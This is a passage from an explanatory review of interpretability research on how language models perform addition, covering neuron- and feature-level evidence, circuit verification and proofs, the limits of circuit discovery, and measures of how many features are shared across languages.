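Each neuron's activity rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and it writes to the circle with the same period. For 6+8, the neurons with period 10 indicate that the sum ends in 4. As in the small modular networks, using several circles helps separate the right answer from wrong ones. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons with period 2, which distinguish odd sums from even ones, the model gave more probability to the answers just above and below the right one.

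The table shows the effect of setting all 28 neurons to zero, and of setting all the other MLP neurons in layer 18 to zero instead. The rest of the model stayed intact in both cases. For months, weekdays and hours, the figures cover only questions that count forward by one cycle or less.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |
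| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution on all four tasks. But with them switched off, the model still answers far more questions correctly than it could by guessing, so it must have other ways to get some sums right. The set of 28 is probably incomplete too. When only those neurons were active, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers missed some neurons with long periods.

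The 28 neurons also matter when the question is worded differently, since switching them off lowered accuracy on all six alternative wordings that Feucht and colleagues tried. Llama did badly on some of these wordings even with the neurons on. It got 81% of the standard month questions right, but only 19% when asked when a pregnant woman would give birth.

The study also partly explains how individual neurons combine two numbers, which earlier work on language models had left open. A neuron in Llama's MLP takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mainly on the starting month, day or hour, and the other depends mainly on how far to count. For example, one neuron with period 5 has a factor that responds to hours divisible by 5 and another that responds to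 offsets such as 1, 6 and 11. The Clock algorithm requires products of this kind. On plain sums, however, both factors in every neuron respond to both numbers, and it is harder to tell what each contributes.

### Limits of the months study

Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the sum directly. They fitted circles to the model's states during plain addition, then used them to alter its states during other tasks. For "four months after March", moving the state from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average in all the tasks, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Results also varied between prompts, with the method working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study from the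 interpretability company Goodfire, the researchers concede that their story is "compelling, but incomplete". They think models reuse machinery because training has to fit many abilities into a limited number of parameters.

Weekdays don't fit neatly either. The exchanges between weekdays and sums made sense only if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best if Monday counted as 2 (with Saturday as 0). The 28 neurons clearly matter for these questions, so Llama seems to be adding something, but Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how it numbers the days.

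The study covers one model, and all its questions count forwards. It doesn't show whether the same neurons help with "four months before July" or with the number of months between July and September. This matters because a concept of addition should be connected to related concepts such as subtraction. The study also doesn't examine how the model turns 14 into February, the step where it makes many of its mistakes.

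### Addition in citations and tables

The month questions are still easy to recognize as sums. Feucht and colleagues started from these questions and looked for the mechanism that produces the answers. Lindsey and colleagues instead started from a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked at which ordinary texts activated it. They had found this feature, a lookup-table feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, in the trace of 36+59.

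Two of the texts were tables with no instruction to add. One listed astronomical measurements, each with a start time and an end time. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the feature fired where a measurement had started at minute 6 and the model predicted an end at minute 45. The other listed business costs that rose by almost $9,000 a row, with $35,820 following $26,880.

The feature also fired in academic citations. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. The citation doesn't mention 1959, so the model had to supply it. Lindsey and colleagues traced this prediction and found five features they recognised from their graphs of simple sums. These worked with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded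 in years ending in 0.

To check that the lookup-table feature affected the prediction, researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9. Since 9+9 is 18, the swap should make the predicted year end in 8, and the prediction did change from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence of reuse, because the replacement feature had the same effect on a date as it should have on a sum.

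In these examples the model writes the sum as soon as it has computed it, but sometimes the sum is only an intermediate step. Claude correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The attribution graph suggests that the features for 4+5 push the model towards writing 9, as they would in a plain sum. They also seem to combine with features that respond to the type of expression to activate others that use 9 in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues treat this as a hint of a general strategy, in which the same lookup-table features serve many calculations and the context determines how the result is used.

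These cases show that Claude can reuse its addition features, but not how often it does. The researchers found the cases by looking at texts where the feature was active, so they would have missed texts where the model added in some other way. They also don't know how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

Similar reuse occurs in at least one other numerical mechanism. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". They found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. They then searched ordinary text for other places where these heads were active, and found that the heads also help predict the ends of tweets quoted in news articles and line up tables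 made of typed characters. The internal geometry also matched one that researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it helps determine when the model starts a new line.

### Sums in words and in other languages

Language models are much worse at adding numbers written as words (forty-four plus twenty-two) than as digits (44 + 22), though a person who can do one can also do the other. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*). Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

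They then asked whether the models used the same neurons in each format. For every problem, they compared a prompt such as "44 + 22 =" with the same prompt with the plus changed to a minus, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for its first answer over its second. These were the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the method finds the neurons the model actually uses rather than those it would need to answer correctly. They defined each format's circuit as the 1% of neurons that contributed most.

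The overlap between the circuits for digits and for English words averaged 0.145, meaning that 14.5% of all the neurons in the two circuits combined were in both. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap would share about a quarter of their neurons. The overlap with the digit circuit was 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit shares far more neurons with the digit circuit than chance would produce, although most of their neurons differ.

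Models with more overlap were also better at sums in English words, with a correlation of 0.75. Within a model, reliance on the circuit for digits tended to be heavier on the sums in words that it solved than on those it got wrong. Its answer was almost always wrong when it hardly used that circuit, and more likely to be right when it did, although it could still fail for other reasons. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, these models contain circuitry for adding but often fail to activate it. When de Varda and colleagues balanced the problems for difficulty, a circuit found in any of the formats, not just the one for digits, predicted success in the others.

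Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reuse. They tested three Llama models on plain sums, Python code and word problems, all with a single number as the answer. For each format, they ranked neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest when they took the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and that each also uses some of its own.

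In Llama-3-8B, about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to restore nearly all of the full model's performance on addition and subtraction when every other MLP neuron in those layers was set to its average activity. Setting the shared neurons to their average activity instead greatly reduced performance in all three formats, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

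Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as plain arithmetic. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the model usually fails because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit.

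That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. The two runs involve the same numbers, and by this point the neurons in the successful run already carry information about the answer. Copying them could correct the failed run even if that run had been relying on other neurons. The experiment does show that the later parts of the model can use the same signals in each format. The tests that removed the shared neurons are better evidence that each format depends on them.

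The shared neurons also don't all do exactly the same thing in every format. Naganna and colleagues sorted them by the types of rule that Nikankin and colleagues defined, and a neuron can follow several types at once. For addition, 54% of the neurons followed exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats. The average over the four arithmetic operations was 31%. Partial agreement was much higher, so most neurons seem to keep some of their role and change the rest.

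The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Naganna and colleagues identified the shared neurons using only problems that the models had solved and that required a number as the answer. De Varda and colleagues included the many problems their models got wrong, and their formats required the models to handle number words. Some of the neurons that differ between their circuits may process these words rather than perform addition. That would fit the month questions, where Llama often adds correctly but then fails to convert the result.

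### Is the shared circuit specific to arithmetic?

Shared parts would be weak evidence that tasks reuse an addition mechanism if a model needs those parts for almost any short prompt. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* by comparing circuits, made up of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, for ten tasks in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B. To see whether one task's circuit could perform another task, they ran the model on the second task with that circuit's connections intact and replaced the activity on every other connection with activity from a prompt that had a different answer.

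Circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were fairly similar, and each could largely perform the other's task. Circuits for grammar, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", were largely separate from both. Which circuit the model used depended more on the task than on whether the prompt used numerals or words. When the model had to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating it, it mostly used a different circuit from the one that calculated the same expression. In Llama, however, the circuit for spelling out could still calculate reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary connections that their method includes when it fixes the size of a circuit in advance.

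These results make it less likely that the shared neurons in the other studies are only general-purpose parts. However, Llama's circuit for calculating and its circuit for saying which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in "6 + 2 * 5", could not fully replace each other. Llama still got almost all of the questions about order right. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models may calculate without first working out the order of the steps, perhaps by handling several terms at once. People who understand arithmetic would normally use their knowledge of the order when they calculate, so this counts somewhat against a single, well-connected concept. The trace of (4+5)*3 in Claude does contain an intermediate 9, but it covers only one prompt in a different model.

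### Ordinary addition with an extra step

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested models on addition with a changed rule. They gave the models examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then asked for 3+3. A model that follows the pattern should answer 7. All six models could do this to some extent and improved with more examples. The researchers wanted to know whether the models had found a new way to add or were adding normally and then adding 1.

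In Gemma-2 9B, the researchers traced the change to six attention heads in the later layers. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model followed the false pattern 86% of the time. When they replaced the output of these six heads with the output the same heads produced on a prompt of correct sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made almost no difference. The model must therefore still be computing the ordinary sum when it answers 7, and the six heads change the result afterwards.

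Each head supplies only part of the change. For example, one raises the score of the next number up, and another raises the scores of all larger digits. Ye and colleagues found that the same heads also help when the pattern adds 2, when every answer to a multiple-choice question shifts by one letter, and when the model has to shift letters along the alphabet to encode a message. On the two tasks with letters, the model could still sometimes follow the pattern without these heads. So the step that adds 1 can be reused for letters as well as numbers.

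The heads also take part in base-8 addition, where the model does badly. Base 8 has only the digits 0 to 7, so the number eight is written 10. The sum 60+16 is 76 in both bases, but 25+16 is 43 in base 8 instead of 41, and 13+35 is 50 instead of 48. Ye and colleagues gave the model 32 correct examples and then tested it on 100 problems of each of these three types. It got 93 right when the two bases gave the same answer, 14 when only the last digit differed, as in 25+16, and 16 when both digits differed, as in 13+35. Most of its wrong answers on the last two types were the base-10 sum.

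If a test mixed the three types, many answers that the model reached by adding in base 10 would count as correct. Someone who understands why we carry at ten can learn to carry at eight instead, but Gemma seems to add in base 10 and then try to adjust the result, as Llama does with months.

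## How much of an addition circuit do researchers understand?

Whether researchers understand an addition circuit depends on the standard they set for an explanation. At a minimum, someone should be able to predict the model's answers from the explanation alone. For a model that always adds correctly, "it adds" meets this standard, but it doesn't describe anything inside the model. Predictions are therefore more informative when they cover the model's mistakes or its answers after an intervention. A better explanation also identifies the parts of the model that produce the answer, and is supported by experiments that change those parts. The most demanding standard is to account for everything in the computation that could affect the answer.

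To show that a model uses an internal state for 95, researchers have to find such a state and show that it affects the model's output. They would have to explain the whole computation to rule out such a state, because it could be in the part nobody has explained.

### Why arithmetic is a good test

Small arithmetic circuits are the best candidates for a full explanation because researchers know the right answer to every sum and, when the numbers are small, can test the model on every input.

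Explanations of arithmetic also let researchers make exact predictions. When researchers swapped one lookup-table feature for another in the journal citation, they could work out beforehand that the year Claude predicted should end in 8, and it did. Nobody can predict as precisely how changing one feature would alter an essay about the French Revolution.

### A verified circuit for whole numbers

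Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as the numbers get longer, since there are ten billion ways to add two five-digit numbers. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) propose a standard for such cases. They call a model "known-good" if researchers understand its algorithm and circuits, have identified and tested all the unusual cases, and measure an accuracy of 99.9999%.

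Researchers trained a two-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and write the answer from left to right. To write the first digit of 44444+55556, the model has to work out whether a carry from the last column will pass through all the others. Fewer than one random sum in 20,000 needs this, but a model that can't do it has no general method for adding. An earlier one-layer model that Quirke and Barez studied was about 99% accurate but failed when a carry had to pass through three or more columns.

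The two-layer model sorts each column into one of three cases. If the digits add up to 10 or more, the column always produces a carry. If they add up to 9, it produces a carry only if it receives one, and if they add up to 8 or less, it never does. The model then combines these results across columns. In the example, 4+6 produces a carry and the four columns with 4+5 pass it on, so the answer starts with 1.

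Quirke and colleagues found that the model relied on 36 nodes, each of which is one attention head or MLP layer at one token position. They ablated nodes to find which digits of the answer each one affected, and found that the outputs of several nodes fell into clusters that matched the three cases. Two earlier hypotheses about the algorithm had failed when tested. Seven other models, including some that added longer numbers, used the same algorithm.

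"Verified" here means supported by experiments, not proved. A model with 99.9999% accuracy could get 10,000 of the ten billion sums wrong. Quirke and colleagues suggest how the MLP layers combine the three cases but don't demonstrate it.

Quirke and colleagues then copied the addition model's weights into a larger untrained model and trained it on addition and subtraction together. In one such model, 42 of the 48 inserted nodes helped with addition, 40 with subtractions that had a positive answer, and 29 with subtractions that had a negative answer. Many of the nodes did all three. The larger model is easier to explain because researchers already know what the inserted nodes did in the addition model. But those nodes changed during training, and attempts to keep them fixed lowered accuracy, so researchers have to check them again. Quirke and colleagues report only progress towards verifying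 the combined model.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A formal proof can test an explanation more strictly than experiments can. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, which pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and copies what it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to prove statements of the form

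$$\text{accuracy} \geq b$$

where a computer calculates $b$ from the model's weights. The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but it requires no understanding of the model. A much shorter proof shows that the model must get a list of numbers right if it gets certain simpler lists right. It needs about four million times less computation and guarantees 95% accuracy. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation are shorter still, but the best of them guarantees only about 70%.

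The guarantees weaken because researchers writing a proof have to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out small irregularities in several weight matrices. These may mostly cancel out in the real model, but unless researchers can show why, they have to assume that all the irregularities push towards a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case errors could become orders of magnitude larger than the real ones. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

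Picking the largest number is simpler than adding, and those models had no MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* applies the approach to a constant-attention network that adds modulo 59, to test its claim that the MLP approximates an integral. The actual error of this approximation was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency, but without trying every pair of numbers, the researchers could prove only an upper bound of 48% to 70%. That bound limits how far the MLP can depart from the integral, but doesn't prove that the network adds correctly. Running the network on all 3,481 pairs would establish that, but wouldn't explain how it adds.

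The same study found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the network's complete scores and the Pizza formula 86%, even though the network's attention can't multiply. Zhong and colleagues had missed this in their earlier account of this kind of network, which showed that the Pizza formula fits the scores from single circles well. The Clock formula fits the complete scores better because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps produce the right answer when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weak. Of the 151 networks the researchers trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, so even for this small task the explanation fits some networks less neatly than others.

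*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that certain idealised networks built from waves add perfectly as their width approaches infinity. The proof supports the algorithm but does not show how closely a trained network of ordinary size follows it.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Explanations of large language models are much less complete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on only about a quarter of prompts, and even those graphs have gaps because they contain error nodes and use attention patterns copied from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy of the model to an approximation of a curve around one point, which becomes less reliable further from that point.

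For addition, researchers can partly make up for these gaps. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the real model and found that the results generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. They also tried to find circuits that would apply to every prompt by reading the fixed connections between features. These connections were generally hard to interpret because many reflect interference between features, but the method worked for sums of small numbers. The patching experiments on open models show which attention heads bring the numbers to the final position.

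These replies support the main steps in the trace of 36+59, but they don't explain, for instance, why the model answered 91 rather than 92 when the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 9. The cause could be in an error node, in attention or in a feature whose label is too simple.

### Several circuits for the same task

If many different circuits can do a task, a researcher who finds one may not have found the one the model uses. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They found two circuits of more than 1,100 connections each that always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Of all the connections in the two circuits, only 4.1% were in both. After 20 searches with a penalty for overlap, only 11 of the 7,382 connections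 that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. Other search methods also gave varying results, and one chose different connections when only the names in the sentences changed.

But the 11 shared connections alone got over 90% of the sentences right. The researchers then reduced them to three, which still got 86.7% right. In the full model, removing any one of the three made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. Chen and colleagues stress that no single connection is essential, and that they could find circuits without any of the three if they searched separately for each of the two sentence patterns in the task. Still, the circuits had more in common than the low overlap suggests.

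Circuits with different connections can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits for rare words were larger and looked specialised. But connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most kinds of word recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They could also swap internal activity between common and rare words without disrupting the task. Their tests did detect the difference in small transformers that used different components for two rules.

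This is a good argument against inferring separate mechanisms from low overlap alone, though it concerns different tasks and models from those Chen and colleagues used. It also applies to addition. De Varda and colleagues found that the circuits for sums in digits and in words share only some of their neurons, but this doesn't by itself show that the model adds in two different ways. Experiments that exchange states between tasks, like those with months and plain sums, are better evidence on that question.

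Neither study of non-unique circuits, where different circuits can explain the same behavior, tested arithmetic. Non-uniqueness is less of a problem for the small networks trained on modular addition, because researchers explain them with an algorithm rather than a list of connections, and the same formulas can describe networks with different weights.

### Are the features really parts of the model?

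Circuit tracing also relies on features learned by an auxiliary network, such as a transcoder, and these may reflect that network more than the model being studied. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many of their features closely match single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these neuron features make up 6% to 37% of all features, depending on model size, but account for 58% to 83% of feature activity. The remaining features varied more between training runs and didn't match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

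This is a problem for transcoders, which researchers introduced because individual neurons are hard to interpret. It is less of a problem for addition, because Nikankin and colleagues found their rules in ordinary neurons, and the 28 neurons that Llama uses for sums and months are also parts of the model itself. If one of Claude's addition features matches a neuron, it is more likely to be real. Features that don't match neurons are in doubt, although they include many specific concepts, such as particular pairs of words, that single neurons represent poorly. The study doesn't cover Claude, so it doesn't show which of Claude's addition features match neurons.

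Researchers may also find interpretable features even where a model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. A language model described each feature from example texts, then used the description to recognise where the feature fired, and the researchers scored how well it did. In the larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones.

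But the random networks' features were simpler, mostly firing on one token or a few, whereas a trained network's features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network can produce a feature for the token "36" because that token enters the network with its own list of numbers. It is much harder to see how a random network could produce a feature that fires on every pair of numbers whose sum ends in 5. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a different way of finding features and detected none of its 175 candidate features in two untrained models and 11 of them in a third.

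Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they train the autoencoder again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing features that reappeared almost every time harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in each run, so they weren't pure noise, but the autoencoders divided that region differently.

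Sparse autoencoders can do well on standard tests even when they are partly random, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders in which parts of every feature stayed at or near their random starting values. On trained language models, these scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On a test that used the features to edit the model's answers, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72, so some intervention tests are also too easy to pass.

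Arithmetic allows stricter checks. For example, operand plots cover every sum instead of a few chosen texts, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used a shuffled helix as a control. The problem does not arise for the small modular networks, because researchers found their circles in the weights without an auxiliary network.

### How the choice of examples affects the circuit

A circuit can also depend on the examples a researcher uses to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and searched for a circuit for each version. They tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, the circuits worked in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For example, one model's circuit for recalling the first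 item in a list of boxes and their contents reproduced 93% of the model's performance on questions about that item but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

A circuit that works on all the examples may combine separate mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit using a mix of addition problems and questions about boxes, they found one that did well on both. But the circuit they had found using addition alone failed on the box questions, and the one found using box questions alone did badly at addition. Most connections in the combined circuit were also in at least one of these separate circuits. Someone who looked only at the combined circuit's performance could wrongly conclude that the model used a single mechanism for both tasks.

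Addition did better than most of the other tasks. Three of its five pairs transferred in both directions and two in one direction. But all five pairs came from one Llama model, and the researchers used only numbers and sums that each fit into a single token. The result may not hold for longer numbers, where carrying is harder. Researchers can reduce that risk by testing a circuit on kinds of addition problems they didn't use to find it, as Feucht and colleagues did when they looked for the same neurons in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

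### Which results meet which standard

The table applies the three standards to the main addition results.

| Result | Predicts outputs | Names the causes | Accounts for the whole computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers, modular addition | Yes | Yes, after revisions | Nearly, for the networks that fit the account |
| Small transformers, five-digit sums | Yes, including rare carries | Yes, for whole heads and MLP layers | No, because the work inside the MLP layers is partly a guess |
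| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 36+59 | Partly | Yes, for the main features | No |
| Llama3-8B, simple rules in neurons | Partly, by showing which sums suffer when a rule is missing | Yes, for many neurons | No |
| GPT-J, numbers on a helix | Partly | Yes for how it stores numbers, no for how it combines them | No |
| Llama 3 8B, digit circuits | Partly, with the intended answer in a third to two thirds of cases | Partly, since it is unclear where carrying happens | No |
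| Llama-3.1-8B, sums and months | Often, when researchers exchange states between tasks | Yes, for one layer | No |

Only the small networks, which were trained solely on arithmetic, come close to meeting the most demanding standard. For language models, the evidence supports the claim that certain states and neurons help produce sums, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms, such as whatever lets Llama get some sums right without the 28 neurons.

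Working out what each component of a circuit does also takes a lot of expert work, some of which AI agents can now do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents a known circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The agents had to propose a role for each component and test it with experiments. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, and one running on GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. On a separate set of small transformers with known circuits, the stronger agents usually started from reasonable hypotheses. They more often failed later, by planning incomplete tests, writing code that didn't run, or reaching no conclusion.

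## How is the sharing of features across languages measured?

Translation is a demanding test of whether a model's internal states represent meanings. The words "small", "petit" and "小" have no letters in common, so a feature that fires on all three isn't responding to spelling. Researchers call such a feature language-agnostic. These features are fairly easy to find, but it's harder to say how much of a model's activity they account for. Researchers have devised several measures, and some give opposite results for the same model.

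### Counting the features two texts share

The simplest measure is intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index. If $F(s)$ is the set of features active on text $s$, the overlap between texts $s$ and $t$ is

$$\text{IoU}(s,t)=\frac{|F(s)\cap F(t)|}{|F(s)\cup F(t)|}$$

Suppose an English paragraph activates 300 features and its French translation activates 260, with 140 in common. Together they activate 300 + 260 − 140 = 420 different features, so the overlap is 140/420, or 0.33.

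This number means little without a comparison, because some features fire on almost any text. Suppose 60 of the 140 shared features respond to things like commas. Two unrelated paragraphs that activate 500 features in total and share only those 60 would score 60/500, or 0.12. Researchers therefore compare the score for translations with the score for unrelated texts in the same two languages.

Lindsey and colleagues measured feature sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using paragraphs on many topics that Claude had translated into French and Chinese. In the first and last layers, the active features were mostly specific to one language. In the middle layers, translations of the same paragraph shared many more features. This fits the idea that early layers assemble tokens into words and late layers turn meanings back into the tokens of a particular language.

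Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, where shared spelling can't contribute much. But each model needs its own auxiliary network to extract features, so part of the difference could come from those networks. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two of Alibaba's open models. For each language, it identified the features most associated with toxic text, then measured how much the lists overlapped. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and somewhat higher in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

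### What can inflate or hide overlap

Lindsey and colleagues counted a feature as active if it fired anywhere in a paragraph. A feature could count as shared even if it fired on a mention of a river bank in the English text and on an unrelated word in the Chinese one. Longer passages give each feature more chances to fire. The count also ignores how strongly a feature fires, so one that is barely active in French counts as much as one that is strongly active in both languages.

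Names, numerals and punctuation often stay the same in translation, which can raise the measured overlap in features between languages. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared the features that the multilingual model BLOOM uses for grammatical agreement in several languages, and found that most of the overlap between Hindi and the others came from features that detect punctuation or parentheses. A shared alphabet may also raise the overlap, because the same tokens then occur in both languages.

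Machine translation could have a similar effect because it tends to follow the original's sentence structure closely. Its output may therefore resemble the source more than a text written independently in the other language would.

The auxiliary network's training data also affects the measured overlap. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent both cross-lingual patterns and rarer language-specific features poorly. Missing features specific to Chinese would make the union too small and the overlap look too high, while missing features shared by English and Chinese would make the overlap look too low.

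### Changing the script, the wording and the language separately

Serbian helps separate some of these influences because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a program can convert one into the other exactly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to study Gemma-3-27B. It compared the features active at the last token of each sentence, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The table gives the average overlap across all layers.

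| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

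Karne's autoencoders have roughly 10 to 20 features active at a time. If each text activates 15, an overlap of 0.39 means that the two texts share about eight features, while 0.13 means they share three or four. Translations shouldn't be expected to reach an overlap of 1, since even paraphrasing an English sentence in English lowers the overlap to 0.63. For the English sentences and Russian paraphrases, the overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

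The results also reduce the worry about machine translation. Professional translators produced the Serbian and Russian sentences used for the score of 0.50, although the two languages are related and have many similar words. Claude wrote the Russian paraphrases, but native speakers checked them and corrected about a tenth. Karne found the same general pattern in two smaller Gemma models, in Llama-3.1-8B, and with autoencoders that had different numbers of features.

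Measuring features at the last token avoids counting those that are active only earlier in the text. Karne also tried averaging over all the tokens, which ranked the comparisons in the same order but didn't separate them as cleanly from their baselines. However, the last token may not represent everything a sentence means.

A feature that two languages share may still be missing in a third. Karne selected features that fired on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and had labels describing its content, then checked whether they also fired on the Serbian version. The features missed the Serbian version up to four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Karne had chosen features that fired on the English originals. But the features also missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin letters,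 and the selection can't easily explain that difference. Reading the labels alone would not reveal either gap.

Results for slang also show that sharing can shrink when researchers add a third language. *A Universal Vibe* (2026) listed the 100 features most associated with slang for each of English, Hebrew and Russian. At one layer, only 9 features were on all three lists, 32 were on exactly two, and 209 were on just one. To test whether 9 was more than chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the labels "slang" and "literal" within each language 10,000 times and rebuilt the lists each time. They concluded that the shared core was real but small.

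### Scoring each feature by its languages

Language entropy measures how evenly a single feature's activity is spread over several languages. It doesn't require translations, only comparable amounts of text in each language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used it with English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature $f$, they counted the short text sequences in each language $l$ on which it fired, and converted the counts into shares $p_l(f)$ that add up to 1. The score is

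$$H(f)=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

A feature scores 0 if it fires in only one language and 1 if it fires equally often in all five. If 80% of the sequences it fires on are in English and 5% are in each of the other four languages, it scores about 0.48.

Different features can have similar scores. A feature that fires equally in French and German and never in the other three languages scores 0.43, close to the score of the feature that fires mostly in English. The score also doesn't depend on what the feature responds to. A feature that fired on "dog" in English, on the word for "tax" in French and on unrelated words in the other languages could score 1. A feature for commas could also score 1.

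Harrasse and colleagues trained four small 12-layer transformers on text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest divided equally among the other languages. They trained the tokenizer and the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, so that neither would favour English from the start. In all four models, the average entropy was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so shared features don't depend on English as a common reference point. In a model with only four layers, entropy was similar throughout. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size, though the four-layer models also learned from simpler texts.

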